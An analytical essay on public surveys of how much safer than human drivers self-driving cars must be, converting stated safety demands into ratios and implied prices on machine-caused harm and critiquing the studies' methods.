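# How much safer than human drivers must self-driving cars be, and what the answer implies about the price of harm done by machines

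## How a demand for extra safety becomes a price on harm

Self-driving cars, which no human is expected to supervise, will prevent some crashes and cause others. Regulators, engineers and psychologists disagree about how safe these cars must be before a society should allow them on its roads. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed the public for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* and concluded that people would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers.

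One can read the demand for extra safety as a price on harm. If someone rejects a self-driving car that would kill half as many people as human drivers do, and the cars are otherwise alike, that person must think a death caused by a machine is more than twice as bad as one caused by human error. A price of this kind is the amount of benefit, money or task reward that an actor must give up to avoid one unit of harm to others. It also matters outside traffic, because anyone who builds a machine that acts on its own, including an AI agent, has to decide how much of its task the machine should sacrifice to avoid harming others. But deriving a price from survey answers takes several assumptions that the respondents never agreed to.

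### Two ways to find out what risk people accept

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how much benefit a society requires in return for the accidental deaths its technologies cause. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that a society finds an acceptable balance by trial, error and correction, so he used accident records, not opinions, to infer what risks society had been willing to accept. Economists call a preference inferred from conduct a revealed preference, and one inferred from what people say an expressed preference.

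Starr plotted the risk of death against the benefit for several voluntary and involuntary activities. His best-known finding was that the public seems willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed his data and called any number for this ratio speculative. The factor of 1000 is the gap between two curves, and the involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Sorting the activities took judgment, since most drivers would say that they chose to drive. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point along the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted a curve to the other three, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, compared with a best fit of 1.8 for the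 voluntary activities. Curves that differ so much in steepness cross each other, so no single multiple separates them. The estimates of benefit were also uncertain. Starr put the yearly value of electricity at about $1,000 per person, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the utilities' sales.

Even if the factor of 1000 had held up, it would apply only to people who choose to ride in the car. A driver who hands the wheel to a computer gives up control, and so might fairly ask for more safety in return. A bystander is anyone exposed to a risk who neither chose the activity nor gains directly from it. A pedestrian hit by a car did not choose that risk, whether a human or a machine was driving, so Starr's distinction gives no reason to charge more for a death the machine causes.

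In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and some of their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. They asked participants directly how risky and how beneficial each one was, and whether its present risk was acceptable. Participants mostly thought that present risks were too high. This is a problem for Starr's method, which assumes that people accept the present balance of risk and benefit.

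Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 83 US residents recruited online, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could. Participants marked each activity as too risky, acceptable, or safe enough that it could be riskier. Those who chose "too risky" said how many times safer the activity would have to be to become acceptable. For ordinary motor vehicles, the average answer was 7.9 in the group that rated risks first and 4.7 in the group that rated benefits first. People therefore ask for at least as large an improvement in the cars they already drive as in self-driving cars, so the demand for a large improvement is not specific to self-driving cars.

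The two methods also give different answers for self-driving cars. Liu, Wang and Vincent point out in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that, by Starr's reasoning, the cars would be acceptable as soon as they were as safe as human drivers, because they promise at least the same benefits. The researchers doubt that the public would agree, and prefer to ask people directly.

### From percent safer to a safety ratio

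People state safety sometimes as a percentage and sometimes as a multiple, and the two are easy to muddle. "Percent safer", written p, is the share of human-driver crashes or deaths that the machine avoids. The safety ratio, written k, is the human-driver harm rate divided by the machine's harm rate. If human drivers cause h deaths over some distance, a machine that is p safer causes (1 − p)h deaths over the same distance, so

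k = h / ((1 − p)h) = 1 / (1 − p).

| Percent safer (p) | Machine deaths for every 100 human-driver deaths | Safety ratio (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 75% | 25 | 4 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |

"Four to five times as safe" and "75 to 80 percent safer" are therefore the same demand, though the multiple sounds larger. k also rises faster at higher percentages. Going from 10% to 15% safer raises k by less than 0.1, while going from 75% to 80% raises it by 1.

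This means that the average demand depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one person would accept a car that is as safe as human drivers (p = 0, k = 1) and another wants it to be 90% safer (k = 10). Their average percentage is 45%, which converts to a ratio of 1.8, while the average of their ratios is 5.5. The geometric mean, which Fox-Glassman and Weber used, is 3.2. All three are correct, but the largest is about three times the smallest, so a comparison of two surveys has to start with how each one averaged its answers.

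Both measures also depend on the human benchmark, h, which is the crash rate of human drivers for a stated place, road type and crash severity. A car can be five times as safe as human drivers on city streets but no safer on motorways.

### From a safety ratio to a price

The surveys yield a ratio. The price is a further inference from it, which goes as follows.

Let r be the risk of death with human drivers and D the badness of one death that a human driver causes. Let w be the harm weight: how many units of human-caused harm are as bad as one unit of machine-caused harm. If w = 1, there is no premium on machine harm. Now imagine that engineers make the self-driving car safer step by step until a person no longer cares which kind of car is on the road. At that point the machine's risk is r/k. If both cars bring the same benefits, the expected harms must balance:

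r × D = (r/k) × w × D, and therefore w = k.

Someone who considers 20 deaths caused by self-driving cars as bad as 90 caused by human drivers treats each death caused by a self-driving car as equal to 4.5 caused by human drivers.

To value D in money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together are expected to prevent one death. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes a ballot on which each household writes the most it would pay for a safety programme, and the agency adds up the answers. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 2026, lists that figure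 for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

Multiplying $14.2 million by 4.5, the middle of the range from the surveys, gives $63.9 million for one death by machine. No agency uses this figure. It is a worked example of what the premium would imply. A regulator who applied it would spend up to $63.9 million to prevent one death by self-driving car but no more than $14.2 million to prevent one death by human driver. At the margin, the money that saves one person from a self-driving car could have saved four or five from human drivers.

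The same weight would also keep human drivers on the road. Suppose they kill 100 people a year in some region and a self-driving fleet would kill 40. With w = 4.5, the 40 deaths count as 180, so the fleet fails the test and 60 more people die each year than if it had replaced the human drivers. With w = 1, the fleet passes if it would kill fewer than 100 people, which is roughly the rule lawyers call positive risk balance.

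US regulation has one recent precedent for multiplying the value of a life, though the multiplier depended on the victim's age, not the cause of death. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which sets safety rules for consumer goods, began to value the life of anyone under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the Commission withdrew the policy on 24 February 2026. The Commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had written that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. A factor of 4.5 for people killed by software would need a very good argument, given that a factor of two for children lasted less than two years.

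### When the ratio is not a price

The equation w = k holds only when a person is indifferent between human-driven and self-driving cars, gets equal benefits from both, and believes the stated risks. Survey answers can violate all three conditions.

Benefits are the easiest to put into the formula. Let b be the extra benefit, in money per year, that a person gets from a self-driving car over a human-driven one. Balancing the two sides again gives

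w = k × (1 + b / (r × D)).

If the yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000, a round figure, and D is $14.2 million, then r × D is $1,420 a year. Someone who demands k = 4.5 but would pay $1,000 a year to keep driving has b = −1,000 and a harm weight of only 1.3. At about $1,100 a year the premium disappears, and the person demands the extra safety only to make up for no longer driving. Assuming equal benefits can also make the harm weight too low. A commuter who would gain $1,420 a year in free time, and still insists on 4.5, has a harm weight of 9. These sums change the result so much because the yearly risk is itself valued at only $1,420. Equal benefits is a safer assumption for a bystander, who gets nothing from either car.

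A larger worry is that people who name a ratio may be naming a wish. Fox-Glassman and Weber did try to rule this out. Their instructions defined an acceptable risk as one that is "good enough", in the sense that more safety would not be worth what it costs to restrict or alter the activity. But the answers do not look like prices. Participants wanted police work to be 12 to 15 times safer and skiing 7 to 12 times safer, and nobody would conclude that they think a death on the ski slope ten times as bad as other deaths. Handguns, which they rated the riskiest item on the list, needed almost no improvement. The gap between 7.9 and 4.7 for motor vehicles is hard to square with a settled price too, since the two groups differed only in whether they had first thought about risks or about benefits. (With 83 people split between the groups, some of that gap may be chance.)

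Another difficulty is that the definition of "good enough" makes the answer depend on how much safety costs. A person with w = 1 who believes that engineers can make software five times as safe as a human driver for very little money should ask for exactly that. Training millions of drivers to the same standard would be very expensive, so the same person would ask less of them. The ratio then reflects the cost of improvement and includes no premium on harm.

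People also accept more risk in practice than they say they would. According to Liu and colleagues, the actual risk of death on South Korean roads is about eight times the level that half of their Korean participants would accept from human-driven cars, yet people still use those roads. Part of this exaggeration should cancel in the study's ratio for self-driving cars, which divides the risk that one group says it accepts from human drivers by the risk that another group says it accepts from machines. The ratio is unaffected if both groups exaggerate by the same factor, but it is too high if people exaggerate more about a technology they have never had to give up.

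Then there is disbelief. A survey can stipulate that a car is 4.5 times as safe as a human driver, but it cannot make anyone believe it. Suppose that people think the true machine risk is m times the stated one. The risk that they weigh is then m × r/k, and the balance becomes

r × D = w × (m × r/k) × D, and therefore k = w × m.

A respondent who wants self-driving cars to be 4.5 times as safe as human drivers (k = 4.5) may think that harm done by a machine is 4.5 times as bad as the same harm done by a person (w = 4.5, m = 1). Another respondent may give the same answer while regarding all deaths as equally bad, because they assume the true death rate is 4.5 times what the manufacturer admits (w = 1, m = 4.5). Measuring k more precisely can't distinguish distrust of the manufacturer from a belief that machine harm is worse.

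Some evidence suggests that distrust explains a good part of the demand for extra safety. Liu and colleagues asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car, and told both groups that the ride was as safe as the average for all human drivers. The students then rated, on scales from 1 to 10, their fear and dread, their trust in the driving and how acceptable they found the risk. They found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving car, and lower trust accounted for the difference, while stronger negative feeling did not. This is roughly what one would expect if m were well above 1, but it does not measure m. The trust question asked about "driving performance", which mixes a belief about crash rates with a general attitude, and ratings given in one sitting cannot establish that lower trust made the risk less acceptable.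 Also, 207 of the students had no driving experience. A better survey would give each respondent the car's official crash rate, ask them to guess the real one, and divide the guess by the official rate.

The distinction matters for policy because a regulator need not share the public's m. An agency with crash records can estimate the machine's risk itself, and if it then applies the full k, it penalizes the car for a danger it knows does not exist. Good data should also bring m down towards 1 over the years, but if people believe that machine harm is morally worse, there is no particular reason to expect that belief to fade.

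### Riding, licensing and the badness of harm

A single ratio can answer any of three questions: whether I would ride in this car, whether the state should license it, and how bad its harm is.

Whether to ride in a self-driving car is a personal choice that nobody has to justify to society, and comfort, fear and the pleasure of driving are all proper reasons. In another study by Liu and colleagues, lower trust and stronger negative feeling both helped to explain why participants were less willing to ride in the self-driving car, but only trust explained why they found its risk less acceptable. A person can accept a car's risk and still be frightened of the car.

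Licensing concerns what other people may do. Someone who would never ride a motorcycle can still think motorcycles should be legal, and someone who would happily ride in a self-driving car may want the regulator to insist on a wide safety margin, because the crash data are thin or because one software fault could affect every car in a fleet on the same day. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked about this kind of judgment when they told participants that a risk was too high if it called for serious action such as legislation. People can sensibly want a margin for uncertainty without thinking that one death is worse than another.

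Only the question about harm yields w. To ask it, a researcher has to leave out the ride, the licence and the probabilities. The researcher tells participants that a car has struck and killed a pedestrian, varies whether a person or a computer was driving, and asks how bad that is, so participants have no benefit to weigh and no official crash rate to doubt.

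## Surveys of the death rate people would accept

The ratio of four to five comes from a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, in northern China. Liu and colleagues randomly divided them into two groups. One group judged how acceptable various death rates would be with human drivers, the other judged the same rates with self-driving cars, and the researchers calculated the ratio from the difference between the groups. A press release, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), reported that the respondents "believe" self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe, but no respondent was asked to compare the two. People who see only one kind of car can't deliberately exaggerate the contrast, which is an advantage of this design, but the design also makes the ratio depend heavily on how the researchers calculated it.

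In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues ran the same survey with 549 people in South Korea and added three smaller studies, two to explain the ratio and one to check it.

### From ratings to a ratio

Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls, bus stations and residential areas. Everyone first read statistics on road deaths and injuries in their own country, in the United States and worldwide. The self-driving group also read a description of the cars and was told that they would provide all daily transport in future.

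Participants then rated each risk on a list as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". A typical item was that one person in every 10,000 dies in a road crash each year. The list for deaths had eight frequencies, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, and the lists for injuries and property damage ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Because the items describe the risk to a whole population and not the risk of a single ride, the answers are better evidence of what respondents think a society should tolerate than of whether they would get into the car.

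The researchers counted "easy to accept" and "fully accept" as acceptance and plotted the share of acceptances against the logarithm of the frequency. In each group the points lay close to a straight line, so acceptance fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with every tenfold rise in the risk. For each acceptance rate from 30% to 80%, in steps of 10, they used the lines to find the frequency at which each group reached that rate, and divided the frequency for human drivers by the one for self-driving cars. They then averaged the six ratios. Half of the South Koreans, for example, accepted a yearly death risk of 1 in 100,000 from human drivers but only about 1 in 455,000 from self-driving cars, a ratio of 4.6.

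| Type of harm | Mean safety ratio, South Korea | Mean safety ratio, China |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Injuries | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The Chinese figures are a reanalysis of the original Tianjin answers, extended to injuries and property damage. The agreement between the countries on deaths therefore rests on the original finding and one replication by an overlapping team, although the paper can appear to report two new surveys.

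In Tianjin, people demanded more extra safety for property damage than for injuries. If they demanded it because being killed by a machine seems especially bad, we would expect them to demand much less for dented bumpers. Distrust would produce something more like this pattern, because someone who doubts the official crash rate (m above 1 in k = w × m) should doubt it for every kind of crash. This evidence is tentative, since the table of ratios has no margins of error.

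### Why a small gap gives a large ratio

Suppose that acceptance falls by b percentage points for each tenfold rise in frequency, in both groups, and that at any given frequency d points fewer people accept the risk from self-driving cars. If A is the acceptance rate and f the frequency, the two lines are

human-driven: A = a − b × log₁₀(f)

self-driving: A = a − d − b × log₁₀(f)

To bring the self-driving line up to the same acceptance rate, the frequency has to fall by d/b tenfold steps. The ratio of the two frequencies is therefore

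k = 10^(d/b).

To illustrate with made-up numbers, if the gap d is 10 points and the slope b is 15, then k = 4.6. If the gap is 5 points, k = 2.2. Halving the gap always replaces the ratio k with its square root, so a modest change in how many people tick "easy to accept" lowers the demand from nearly five times the safety to about twice.

The real slopes are about this size. Liu and colleagues published the fitted equation for each group, and the table below restates those for deaths. The last column shows the result of putting each country's actual road death rate into the equations.

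| Group | Points lost per tenfold rise in risk | Yearly death risk that half accept | Share accepting the actual road death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, human-driven | 28 | 1 in 100,000 | 24% |
| South Korea, self-driving | 22 | 1 in 455,000 | 15% |
| Tianjin, human-driven | 18 | 1 in 476,000 | 14% |
| Tianjin, self-driving | 17 | 1 in 2 million | 8% |

At one death per 100,000 people a year, the equations put acceptance in South Korea at 50% for human drivers and 35% for self-driving cars. In Tianjin the figures are 37% and 29%, a gap of about eight points, or some 22 people in a group of 260. The gap is probably real, but its exact size matters a great deal. Even rounding matters. The published Tianjin coefficients have three decimals, and the ratio at 50% acceptance calculated from them is 3.8, compared with 4.3 in the researchers' table.

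Another result from the same study gives a rough margin of error. With both countries pooled, acceptance of deaths was 11.6 points lower for self-driving cars, with a standard error of 2.9. Acceptance falls by about 21 points for each tenfold rise in the death rate, averaged across the four groups, so k comes out at 3.5, with a range of 1.9 to 6.6 at two standard errors either way. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the slope, and the eight percentages from each group are not independent, because the same people produced all of them. Still, a range from about two to nearly seven seems a fairer description of the evidence than "four to five". The lines fit very well (R², the share of variation that the line accounts for, is above 0.9 everywhere), but that shows only that acceptance falls steadily as deaths become more common, not that the distance between two lines has been measured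 precisely.

The lines are also not parallel, so the ratio depends on where one reads it off.

| Share of respondents accepting the risk | Ratio for deaths, South Korea | Ratio for deaths, Tianjin |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 5.6 (extrapolated) |
| 80% | 8.7 (extrapolated) | 6.4 (extrapolated) |

The extrapolated ratios rely on risks rarer than the rarest one on the questionnaire, which was 1 in 10 million. To get 80% acceptance for self-driving cars in Tianjin, the researchers had to extend the line to about 1 death per 133 million people a year, or around ten road deaths a year in a country the size of China. Without the extrapolated values, the averages drop from 5.5 to 4.8 in South Korea and from 4.7 to about 4 in Tianjin. A straight line is also unreliable at the extremes. The South Korean line for human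 driving passes 100% acceptance before it reaches the rarest risk on the questionnaire.

My larger doubt is about the list itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers. Someone who has no feeling for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million may just see the items as ranked from bad to mild and start accepting somewhere in the middle. The slope b would then depend on how wide a range the researchers chose. In the extreme case, where only an item's position on the list mattered, stretching the list from four tenfold steps to eight would halve b and square the ratio, from 4.7 to 22. Real respondents are surely not that insensitive, but each type of harm had only one list, so the data can't show how much the ratio depends on the list.

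The Tianjin participants were also a convenience sample, and only about one in twenty was 50 or older. Because they were randomly assigned, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the ratio may not hold for China as a whole.

### Most respondents rejected human driving too

The acceptance shares in the table above imply that roughly three quarters of the South Koreans and six in seven of the Tianjin residents rejected human driving at its actual death rate, shortly after reading the statistics on it. In South Korea, the actual death rate was about eight times the rate that half of the participants accepted from human drivers and 38 times the rate that half accepted from self-driving cars. In China, the multiples were about 90 and 376, using the World Health Organization's estimate of 18.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

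Part of the reason must be the wording. "Hard to accept" counts as a rejection, but a decent person might well say that about thousands of road deaths a year and still have no intention of giving up driving to prevent them. The acceptance rate measures how many people are comfortable with a risk, which is fewer than would tolerate it.

This also affects the ratio. A regulator who wants to replace human drivers might ask how safe self-driving cars must be for as many people to accept them as accept human driving today. The fitted lines give an estimate at the actual death rates, which are well inside the range that participants saw. In South Korea, 24% accepted human driving at its actual death rate, and self-driving cars would reach 24% if they were about 2.7 times as safe. For Tianjin, the same calculation gives about 2.5. The published averages are higher because they come from acceptance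 rates of 30% to 80%, which human driving does not reach at its actual death rate in either place.

Liu and colleagues drew two criteria from the Tianjin data, and commentators have mixed them up. Under the relative criterion, self-driving cars are "tolerable" if they are four to five times as safe as human drivers. Under the absolute criterion, a risk is "broadly acceptable" once half of the respondents accept it, which would require about a hundredfold improvement or more on current traffic, close to the record of railways and airlines. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* divided the global death rate of 17.4 per 100,000 by four to five and reported that three to five deaths per 100,000 would be acceptable. According to the Tianjin equations, only about a fifth of respondents would accept self-driving cars at that rate, which is more than the 15% or so who accept human driving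 at the global rate but well short of half.

The categories also leave it unclear how to treat a car that is twice as safe as a human driver, and the policy argument is about such cars. Cars that are no safer than human drivers are "unacceptable", and cars four to five times as safe are "tolerable". In the follow-up, the researchers say they do not intend regulators to use the scheme immediately, and they warn that a strict threshold could lead to more deaths by keeping the cars off the road.

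### Trust and fear

The survey can't show why people were harder on self-driving cars. To find out, the researchers used imagined taxi rides in which the human driver and the self-driving car were equally safe. They first questioned 292 Chinese students, then asked 273 South Korean students the same questions and added one about willingness to ride.

Fear differed most between human and machine drivers. On a ten-point scale, average fear and dread was 4.0 for a human driver and 6.3 for a machine among the Chinese students, and 3.5 and 6.4 among the South Koreans. Trust was only about one point lower for the machine in each study. The acceptability of the risk differed even less, at 5.4 for a human driver and 4.7 for a machine among the Chinese students, and 4.6 and 4.0 among the South Koreans.

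Liu and colleagues then used mediation analysis to split the drop in acceptability into a part explained by trust, a part explained by fear, and a remainder.

| Part of the drop in risk acceptance | Chinese students | South Korean students |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.73 | −0.56 |
| Through lower trust | −0.48 | −0.22 |
| Through fear and dread | +0.23 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
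| Remainder | −0.49 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

The researchers attribute the result to trust rather than fear because trust is the only path whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero in both studies. I think their conclusion about fear holds up reasonably well. The students were clearly more afraid of the self-driving taxi, but once the model included trust, fear did little to predict how acceptable they found the risk. Fear mattered far more for willingness to ride, accounting for about 1.2 points of the South Korean students' 1.5-point drop, while trust accounted for 0.4.

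These studies suggest that distrust explains part of the drop, but they can't show that it explains all of it. Trust accounts for about two thirds of the drop among the Chinese students and two fifths among the South Koreans, and in both studies the remainder is slightly larger than the part attributed to trust. The remainder is "not significant" only in the sense that the samples were too small to distinguish it from zero. For the Chinese students its interval runs from −1.07 to 0.08, so it could be larger than the entire observed drop. If some people do think that harm done by a machine is worse in itself, their view would show up in that remainder.

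### A taxi five times as safe

If people really want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, they should find a car that safe about as acceptable as a human driver. Liu and colleagues tested this with 120 more South Koreans, who imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They rated its risk at 4.61 out of 10, almost the same as the 4.62 that the human-driven taxi had scored. Trust was also almost equal, at 6.0 for the self-driving taxi and 6.1 for the human-driven one, but fear remained much higher, at 5.4 against 3.5.

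The researchers treat the match as support for the ratio, but it would be much stronger support if they had also tried a taxi that was twice or ten times as safe. The South Korean students had given a self-driving taxi of average safety about 4.0, and making it five times as safe raised the score by 0.6. If acceptance climbs steadily with the logarithm of k, a taxi twice as safe would score about 4.3 and one ten times as safe about 4.9. Judging by the spread of answers in the earlier taxi study, a comparison between groups of this size has a margin of error of about half a point either way, so both of those taxis would probably have passed the same test.

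For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that people regard the two taxis as equal. Willingness to ride was 5.6 for the safer self-driving taxi and 6.0 for the human-driven one. That gap is also not significant, but it is nearly as large as the 0.56-point drop in risk acceptance that counted as a finding in the earlier study.

The researchers also reused the human-taxi ratings from the earlier South Korean study instead of recruiting a new group, so they did not randomly assign participants to the two taxis in this comparison. The new participants were younger (20.5 years old on average, against 23.7), more of them were women, and fewer had a driving licence (31%, against 52%). The researchers adjusted for these three differences, but not for any others between the samples. If the original human-taxi group happened to give low ratings, the same error affects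 both studies. This is quite possible, since the Chinese students had rated the human taxi almost a full point higher.

The taxi study's question was also about a passenger's own ride, while the survey's was about deaths in a whole population. Agreement between them would be interesting if both measurements were precise, but the taxi study is consistent with quite a few ratios besides five.

### Evidence from other countries

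In an interview about the Tianjin survey, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Peng Liu said that a single survey was not conclusive and that he hoped to repeat it in more countries with larger samples. A South Korean survey followed, but no published study seems to repeat the regression method anywhere else. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* nevertheless cites "four to five times safer" in its account of what society will accept, and *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) still relies on the follow-up for the claim that equal safety is not enough.

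The closest study to a replication used a different method and found a smaller premium. In *Death by automation*, Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020) asked 412 people in The Hague and Delft to make six choices, each among three transport policies for 2045, when about half of Dutch traffic would be self-driving. Each policy specified the yearly deaths caused by conventional cars, by technical failures of self-driving cars, and by deliberate misuse such as hacking, along with the percentage cut in car travel time.

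From these choices the researchers estimated how much each kind of death counted against a policy. If C, T and M are the deaths from conventional cars, technical failures and misuse, and R is the cut in travel time, the attractiveness of a policy is

V = βC + (1 + λ₁)βT + (1 + λ₂)βM + γR,

where β is negative and a λ of zero would mean that the cause of death makes no difference. The factor 1 + λ is the harm weight w. Nothing has to be inferred from a safety ratio, because people are trading deaths against deaths. The method also leaves less room for distrust, since the numbers are deaths that would actually happen under the policy and not a crash rate that a manufacturer promises, though respondents can of course still doubt them.

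A death from technical failure counted as much as 1.5 deaths from conventional cars, and a death from misuse as much as 2.2. *The Social Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems* (Overakker, 2017) reports much higher weights from an earlier Dutch experiment, about 4 for a death from a software bug and about 5.5 for a death from hacking. The two experiments differed in their samples and in what else the policies included, and I don't know which difference matters. If w were also 1.5 in Tianjin, dividing the ratio of 4.7 by it would give a distrust factor of about 3, but this combines results from two countries and two methods.

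The Dutch choices also show how respondents weighed deaths against travel time. In the version with w = 1.5, the estimates imply that they would accept between three and four extra deaths a year from conventional cars for each percentage point cut from travel time, though few people would say so if asked directly.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the premium comes from how rare machine deaths are. Their first group had seen the current figures, 600 deaths a year from conventional cars and none from self-driving ones. A second random group instead saw an expert's forecast of 260 to 400 deaths from conventional cars, 80 to 170 from technical failures and 20 to 80 from misuse. In that group, the weight on technical failures fell to 1.1, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1, and the weight on misuse fell to 1.7. Both declines were statistically significant, even though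 41% of the second group said they had not considered the forecast when choosing.

The researchers also report that the weights fell steadily as the forecast number of machine deaths rose. But this trend is significant only when they exclude people who ignored the forecast, and those people may differ from the rest in other ways. The comparison between the two random groups avoids that problem, and it suggests that much of the extra weight people give technical failures is a reaction to the first few deaths of a new kind. Someone who believed that a death caused by software was morally worse would have no reason to mind each one less because an expert expected more of them.

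## Surveys of how safe a car must be before people will ride in it

Someone can tolerate a death rate on their country's roads and still refuse to ride in a self-driving car. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. They asked a comparable group the same question about a human driver from a ride-sharing company, and people were demanding about human drivers too.

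The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting any data. They expected two biases to raise the level of safety people demand. One is the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. People who think they drive very safely would see little to gain from a car only slightly safer than the average driver. The other is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm that performs as well as or better than a person. Earlier experiments had found it in forecasts of students' performance and in medical diagnosis.

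### Three studies with a human driver for comparison

For Study 1, the polling company YouGov questioned a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, of whom 1,745 answered both key questions. Half of them imagined that Uber and Lyft had begun to offer self-driving cars. The other half imagined that the companies had begun to calculate each human driver's safety level from data collected by the driver's car. Everyone then moved a slider to show the lowest level of safety at which they would take the ride, on a scale of percent safer (p) from 0 to 100.

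Respondents also rated their own driving by estimating what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they do. The median answer was 66%, and only 7% gave an answer below 10%. Just 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

Study 2 had 896 usable respondents, also from YouGov, and measured safety by percentile rank instead of accidents. A respondent who chose 75 wanted a car or driver safer than 75% of US drivers. The median respondent rated their own safety as a driver at the 76th percentile. Study 3 used the same scale with 1,925 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On average, they wanted a self-driving car at the 79th percentile and a human driver at the 68th.

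The median driver is at the 50th percentile by definition, so people who wanted the car to be at the 79th percentile asked for 29 points more than the median. They asked for 18 points more than the median from a human stranger, which is over 60% of the extra safety they demanded from the car. Only the remaining 11 points can count as evidence of a premium on machine harm, so the 79th percentile is a less severe standard for machines than it would look without the human comparison.

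People had reason to set a high bar for any driver, because the question didn't mention fares, waiting times or other ways of getting home, so they gave up nothing by asking for a better one. Comparing the groups removes any inflation the groups share. It also removes most of the effect of giving up control, since a passenger in an Uber isn't steering either, though a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down.

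### Study 1 in safety ratios

Study 1 expressed safety levels as "percent safer," so its thresholds convert directly into safety ratios (k). Apart from the 11%, Shariff and colleagues show the acceptance rates only in a graph, but they also published regressions that predict who would accept each level. The table below uses the regression coefficients to estimate acceptance rates for a 50-year-old white man without a college education who thinks that 66% of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove like him. The coefficients are rounded, so the estimates could be off by about five percentage points.

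| Percent safer (p) | Safety ratio (k) | Chance he would ride in a self-driving car | Chance he would ride with a human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 2 | 24% | 26% |
| 75% | 4 | 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 10 | 77% | 88% |

The rider's willingness jumps between 50% and 75% safer, when the driver becomes safer than the rider rates himself. This happens with both human and machine drivers. The difference between the last two columns is small by comparison.

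The implied safety premium for cars over human drivers depends on the chance of acceptance at which it is measured, as it did in Liu and colleagues' survey of death rates. By linear interpolation, a respondent is as likely to accept a ride as to refuse it when a human driver is about 62% safer or a car is about 64% safer. These figures correspond to safety ratios of 2.6 and 2.8, so the car needs to be only 1.1 times as safe as the human driver. For a 77% chance of acceptance, the human driver needs a safety ratio of 4 and the car needs a ratio of 10, so the car has to be 2.5 times as safe. Most of the premium comes from people who will ride with a very good human driver but want near perfection from a machine.

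The premium reverses at the bottom of the scale. In both YouGov studies, more people would ride in a barely adequate self-driving car than with a barely adequate human driver. In Study 2, 19 respondents would accept a car in the lowest percentile for safety, but only one would accept a human driver in that percentile. Shariff and colleagues suggest that these were enthusiasts who would enjoy the ride regardless of the car's safety record.

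All of this assumes that respondents understood the scale. The researchers suspect that many read "66% of accidents eliminated" as "better than 66% of drivers", which is partly why they changed the scale for Study 2. The conversion into k is wrong for anyone who misread it.

### Why a percentile is not a safety ratio

"Safer than 79% of drivers" is a rank, and to turn a rank into a ratio one needs to know how widely crash rates differ between drivers. If r(X) is the crash rate of a driver who is safer than X% of the others, then

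k = average crash rate / r(X).

In a country where everyone drives about equally well, a car could be safer than 79% of drivers and still crash almost as often as the average driver. A car with the same rank would crash far less often than average in a country with a few terrible drivers and many careful ones.

The next table works out both cases for the averages from Study 3, using two invented countries. In the first country, crash rates are spread evenly between 10% below the average and 10% above it. In the second, they follow an exponential curve, with the riskiest fifth of drivers causing about half of all crashes.

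| Average demand in Study 3 | k if drivers are nearly equal | k if a few drivers cause most crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver, 68th percentile | 1.04 | 2.6 |
| Self-driving car, 79th percentile | 1.06 | 4.2 |
| Car's ratio divided by human driver's ratio | 1.02 | 1.6 |

The same answers imply a premium of 2% in one country and about 60% in the other. The 4.2 happens to match the "four to five times" from Tianjin, but only because of the curve chosen for the second country. (Even with the right curve, converting an average percentile is not the same as averaging everyone's ratios.)

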